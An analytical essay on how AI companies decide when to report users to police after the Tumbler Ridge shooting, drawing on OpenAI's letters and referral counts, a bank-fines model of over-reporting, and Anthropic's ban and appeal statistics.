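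In that letter, dated 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She said OpenAI had since made its reporting criteria more flexible, because a user might be dangerous without discussing a target, a means and a time. She wrote that OpenAI would report the same account under the new criteria if it discovered it today.

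This amounts to an admission by OpenAI, made after it knew how the case had ended, that the old rule was too narrow. The public can't judge how alarming the conversations were. In September the province's attorney general announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in California and said the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI is also fighting an order from the provincial privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

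After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed. The company found the account only after her name became public.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", which was probably before the attack. If OpenAI had rechecked its recent bans then, it might have reported this one in time. By early March its chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to review earlier cases under the new standard. OpenAI also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use.

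### Why punishing missed reports can backfire

One remedy after a case like this is to punish companies that fail to report. Banks must already report suspicious transactions to the government and can be fined for missing some. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) showed mathematically how heavy fines can make these reports useless.

In his model, a bank handles one payment, which may or may not be money laundering. The bank checks the payment and gets a high or low signal of suspicion, which is right more often than not, then decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank reported the payment, not the signal, and chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering in a payment the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent one.

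Suppose 1% of payments are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of laundering is then 8.3% after a high signal and 0.11% after a low one. The bank will report a payment when:

**chance of laundering × chance that the government proves it × fine > cost of reporting**

If the government proves 10% of the laundering that banks don't report, and a report costs the bank $50, the size of the fine determines what the bank does.

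| Fine for a missed report | What the bank reports | Reports per 10,000 payments | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $6,000 | Nothing | 0 | – |
| $6,000 to about $446,000 | Payments with a high signal | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| Above about $446,000 | Every payment | 10,000 | 1% |

With the largest fines, a report tells the government nothing, because it already knew that 1% of payments were laundering. The bank also has no reason to keep checking payments that it will report anyway. (The example holds the government's effort fixed, whereas in the full model the government adjusts it.)

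Takáts concluded that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government investigates more harmful crimes harder, so the bank is already more likely to be caught, and raising the fine as well would push it to report everything. He suggested lower fines, and perhaps a fee for each report, since every weak report makes the others less informative.

His evidence came from the United States. Fines had risen over the previous ten years, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks had filed more reports. But prosecutions for money laundering had fallen, and estimates of the amount laundered had stayed stable. Regulators had also noticed "defensive filing". This fits the model, but prosecutions can fall for many reasons, and nobody can measure the amount laundered very well.

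Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used more detailed data on the reports that Italian banks filed before and after inspections. They found that inspections led banks to file more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This doesn't refute Takáts's model, in which some pressure is useful, because the Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections. Over-reporting isn't inevitable, since in the Netherlands the number of reports fell and their quality improved.

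### Have OpenAI's reports to police risen?

OpenAI's incentives now look much like those of the bank in the model. Its failure to report an account led to a lawsuit from a province, a summons from ministers and a public apology by Altman. Mistakenly reporting an account would probably harm the company much less.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, takes the figure from a company post of 30 October. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI reported roughly one user in a million at most that quarter.

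The number has probably risen since 2025, because the new criteria are easier to meet, but OpenAI has published no figure for any earlier quarter. Police seem to be asking OpenAI for more user data. OpenAI reports 10 emergency requests from governments in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 28 in the first half of 2026. These counts don't show how often OpenAI went to the police itself.

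Nobody appears to have published a measure of the reports' quality. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI's post doesn't break down the number of referrals by outcome or place. OpenAI says the reports are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news stories as examples.

One case concerns a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, so police must have arrested him in June, before the quarter the figure covers. He denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police had much less context than OpenAI's reviewers. This resembles the problem in Takáts's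 model that a short report can't convey everything the bank knows.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. It hasn't said whether the report will include outcomes. The most useful figure would be the share of OpenAI's referrals to police that police considered credible after looking into them. To find out what it misses, OpenAI would also need police help to learn how many of the people it banned but didn't report went on to commit violence.

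### Bans, appeals and reversals

Far more users lose their accounts than are reported to the police. OpenAI's transparency page gives no totals for bans or appeals, and its *Transparency Report 2025*, which it publishes under EU law, covers a period before the shooting. Anthropic has published totals every six months, most recently in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
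|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | about 2.9% | about 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The last row looks very different from the others. Anthropic reversed about one in 30 appealed bans in the second half of 2025, and it reversed about one in nine in the next six months. Between the two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain why. Its automated detection may have become less accurate as it banned more people, or its staff may have become more willing to admit mistakes.

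None of these percentages is the share of bans that were wrong. About 96.5% of the users banned in early 2026 apparently never appealed, and Anthropic reports nothing about whether those bans were right. If only wrongful bans are ever reversed, then:

**wrongful bans = reversals / (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)**

The published totals are compatible with very different numbers of wrongful bans. If half of wrongly banned users appeal and 80% of them win, the 42,000 reversals imply 105,000 wrongful bans, or 0.9% of all bans. If only 5% appeal and half of them win, the same reversals imply 1.68 million wrongful bans, or 15%.

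Either assumption could be realistic, since an innocent user might appeal at once or switch to another chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a user has to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. The company also bans accounts created in unsupported locations, and a user there may see little point in appealing a ban that followed the rules. Anthropic could estimate the real error rate by having new reviewers judge a random sample of bans without knowing the first decision. The totals also don't separate violence from other violations, so readers can learn almost nothing from them about cases like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

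### Privacy and public safety

Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that OpenAI's August 2025 description of its police referrals angered many users. Briefly's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, which summarises that article, lists several worries. OpenAI's reviewers might misjudge a conversation, and the company has to work out where a user is before it can send help. Someone could also pose as another person and type threats to send armed police to that person's home. Police who aren't trained to handle mental-health crises can make them worse.

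Wider reporting might also stop people from telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts. OpenAI trains the model to calm such users and direct them to help, so some of the people who most need that response would no longer get it.

The public-safety argument begins with how little a reviewer can see. A reviewer at OpenAI may not know whether a user owns a gun or has threatened a classmate, but the police can often find out. A conversation that seems only mildly worrying on its own could therefore be well worth passing on. How many such reports are worthwhile depends on two things:

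**police enquiries per attack prevented = 1 / (share of reported users who would attack × chance that police stop them)**

If one reported user in 1,000 would commit an attack, and the police would stop one in five of those, it takes 5,000 enquiries to prevent one attack. That could be justified to save eight lives if an enquiry means checking records and making a phone call. It would be much harder to defend if police sent armed officers to somebody's door each time. We can't estimate the true share of attackers from Tumbler Ridge, because that case became known only through the killings, and users who wrote similar things but harmed nobody don't make the news.

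OpenAI has also added steps short of calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks. A wrongly ended chat does far less harm than a wrongful arrest, so OpenAI can reasonably use a lower threshold for ending chats than for calling the police. The limit on detail is closer to de-risking, because a historian gets the same reduced answer as someone planning an attack.

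David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026). This would at least take the decision away from a company that has to weigh its own reputation. But if the law punished only missed reports, and punished them heavily, companies would have good reason to send the police every doubtful case. Canada could reduce that risk by keeping the penalties moderate and requiring companies to publish how many of their reports the police found credible.
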